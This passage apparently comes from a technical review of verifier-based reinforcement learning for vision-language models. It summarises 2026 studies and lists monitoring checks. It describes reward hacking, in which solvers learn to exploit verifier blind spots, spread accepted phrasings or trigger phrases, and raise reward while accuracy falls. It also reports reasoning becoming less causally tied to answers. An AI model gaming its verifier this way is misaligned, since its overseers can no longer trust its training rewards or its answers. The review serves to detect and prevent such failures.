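Rewarding only the final answer leaves the reasoning largely unchecked. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 text-only tasks with rewards for correct answers. To test whether the model used its reasoning, they cut the reasoning short and measured how much the answer changed. On 19 tasks, the reasoning had less effect on the answer after training than before. When they also rewarded reasoning that affected the answer and led another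 model to the same conclusion, both qualities improved and accuracy did not fall.

A verifier can do part of this work for a VLM without seeing the image. In *Learning to Reason About Implicit Multimodal Harm*, Saha, Suresh and colleagues (2026) trained VLMs with 7 to 8 billion parameters to recognize memes in which a harmless picture and a harmless caption are harmful together. The verifier, a text-only model called Qwen3-4B, read the caption and the solver's description, reasoning and verdict. It then gave three scores from 0 to 3 for whether the reasoning connected the picture to the caption, whether it relied on evidence the solver had stated, and whether the verdict followed from the reasoning.

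Most of the reward depended on whether the answer matched the answer key. A correct answer earned 1 point plus up to 0.4 for consistent reasoning, while a wrong answer earned −1 plus up to 0.1. A wrong answer therefore always scored lower than a correct one, however consistent its reasoning.

This protects the solver only when a group contains both correct and wrong answers. If all the answers are wrong, their rewards differ only in the consistency scores. GRPO scales up those small differences when it divides by the standard deviation, so the most consistent wrong answer becomes more likely. For the museum question, that could be a trace that gives the values as 60 and 30 and correctly concludes that their ratio is 2.

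Adding the verifier to the reward slightly improved the reasoning compared with rewarding only the verdict. The average score given by a different model rose by 0.03 to 0.08 on a scale with a maximum of 2.6. On the main dataset, classification scores were unchanged for one solver and rose by 1.0 and 5.3 points for the other two. On other datasets, they changed by −1.5 to +0.1 points, which is within the variation between runs.

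For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the verifier made a much larger difference on a set of memes about COVID-19, where the score was 77.0 with it and 55.0 without it. The solver had scored 74.2 before reinforcement learning, so most of the gap came from a decline in the run without the verifier.

A small verifier can help train a larger solver if the verifier has a narrow task and most of the reward depends on an answer key. The small verifier can't replace a larger VLM that checks the image.

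### Retraining the verifier along with the solver

*Video-FLAIR* (Kulkarni and Fazli, 2026) uses a verifier that looks at the image or video. The solver, either Qwen2.5-VL-7B or Qwen3-VL-8B, learns to choose between a direct answer, a short chain of reasoning and a longer comparison of possible answers. For each question, it writes two answers in each style and two in a style it chooses. The verifier, a separate copy of Qwen3-VL-8B, scores whether the reasoning matches the objects, places and times shown.

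Every 100 training steps, Kulkarni and Fazli retrain the verifier on up to 2,000 pairs of the solver's highest- and lowest-reward answers. The verifier's scores are part of the reward, so retraining could reinforce its errors. To limit this, the reward gives most weight to whether the final answer matches the answer key, and a wrong answer ranks below a correct one even if the verifier scores its reasoning highly.

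The answer key can't correct every mistake. A solution to the museum question that misread two bars but still reached the correct answer, 1.5, could become a preferred example. Retraining on such pairs might keep the verifier familiar with the solver's current style without making it better at reading bars.

| Test | Qwen2.5-VL-7B before (%) | After (%) | Qwen3-VL-8B before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
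| MathVista | 68.4 | 73.8 | 74.1 | 76.3 |
| MMMU | 52.0 | 54.5 | 56.2 | 61.5 |
| HallusionBench | 71.0 | 71.8 | 71.8 | 72.8 |

Of these tests, HallusionBench, which tests whether models misperceive images or invent details, is the closest to checking visual claims. Neither gain on it was statistically significant. The gains on the other tests come from the whole method, which also rewards correct answers and brevity, so they don't show how much the verifier contributed. In *Guided Verifier*, too, most of the improvement appeared only after the solver had been trained with the verifier's guidance.

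### Training without labelled answers

*No Labels, No Problem* introduces VALOR, a system that divides the checking between two models. A language model judges the solver's reasoning, and its verdicts are used as the solver's training reward. A VLM checks whether a separate vision model has located the right objects, and the convincing mistakes it identifies become training examples for the vision model.

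The system outperformed open and proprietary models on spatial reasoning tasks. Splitting the checks between two models would also suit charts. A language model can check the plan to divide one bar's value by another's, and a VLM can check that the system has found the right bar, such as the one for 2020. Finding a bar is easier than reading its height, though, so a chart system would also need a check on the value it reads.

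Without an answer key, the average reward can rise even as the rewards become less accurate. In another label-free experiment in Gupta and Joshi's review, the solver's most common answer served as the key. The share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within about 260 steps, while the average reward kept rising. In one study, reliable labels for 20% of the problems prevented a collapse when the researchers chose the problems deliberately, but not when they chose them at random.

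### Why a verifier can fail later

Training changes the solver's answers, so the verifier's error rates can change too. The solver first stops making the mistakes that the verifier catches, which leaves the ones the verifier tends to miss.

In the text-only results, strong solvers' errors were harder to catch, with the verifier's detection rate falling from 68% for a weak solver to 17% for a strong one. If detection fell by the same amount during training and g stayed at 0.10, J would fall from 0.58 to 0.07. The change within one training run could be smaller, because these figures come from two separate solvers.

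The decline can be much faster if the verifier makes an error that the solver can exploit. For example, the solver's answers might include few elaborate descriptions of bars when a team first tests a chart verifier. If the verifier accepts these descriptions more readily than plain readings, training will make them more common, whether or not they are accurate. A test on the solver's original answers would not show how often the verifier accepts them later.

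### Checks to run during training

The most important check is the solver's accuracy on labelled questions that it doesn't train on. The team should plot it next to the training reward, because the reward can keep rising while the solver gets worse. The other checks help find the cause of a drop in accuracy.

| What to check | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| Accuracy on labelled questions outside the training set | It stalls or falls while the reward rises |
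| f and g on the solver's latest answers | f rises, or J approaches 0 |
| Groups in which the verifier accepts every answer | They become more common, but accuracy doesn't rise |
| Phrases, formats and lengths in accepted answers | One spreads quickly without being more accurate |
| Empty and irrelevant answers | The verifier accepts them |
| Charts edited to make a correct claim false | The verifier still accepts the claim |

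Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring f and g at the start and end of training. Checks in between are also worthwhile, especially early on. With the 4-billion-parameter verifier, the solver peaked at step 39 and the planted tolerance for near misses had taken over by step 50, so a first check at step 100 would have missed both. Labelling about 80 wrong answers at each check is enough to reveal a large change in f.

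An improvement in accuracy doesn't prove that the verdicts caused it. Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on a maths benchmark when its rewards were random, compared with 29.1 points with correct rewards. Researchers still disagree about why random rewards helped, and other model families gained little or got worse with them. A short control run with random rewards shows how much of the improvement would happen anyway. Repeating the main run is also useful, since the same setup can collapse in some runs but not others.

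If accuracy starts to fall, the team should return to the last good version of the solver and add the mistakes the verifier has started accepting to its training data. The team can also mix in rewards from a trusted answer key. In Egashira and colleagues' experiments, using a correct verifier on one step in ten was usually enough to restart a stalled solver's learning, but preventing collapse required one on half the steps. Even then, the solver usually kept the trigger phrase and learned to combine it with correct reasoning. For charts, a program that draws new examples from known data can provide as many trusted rewards as training needs.
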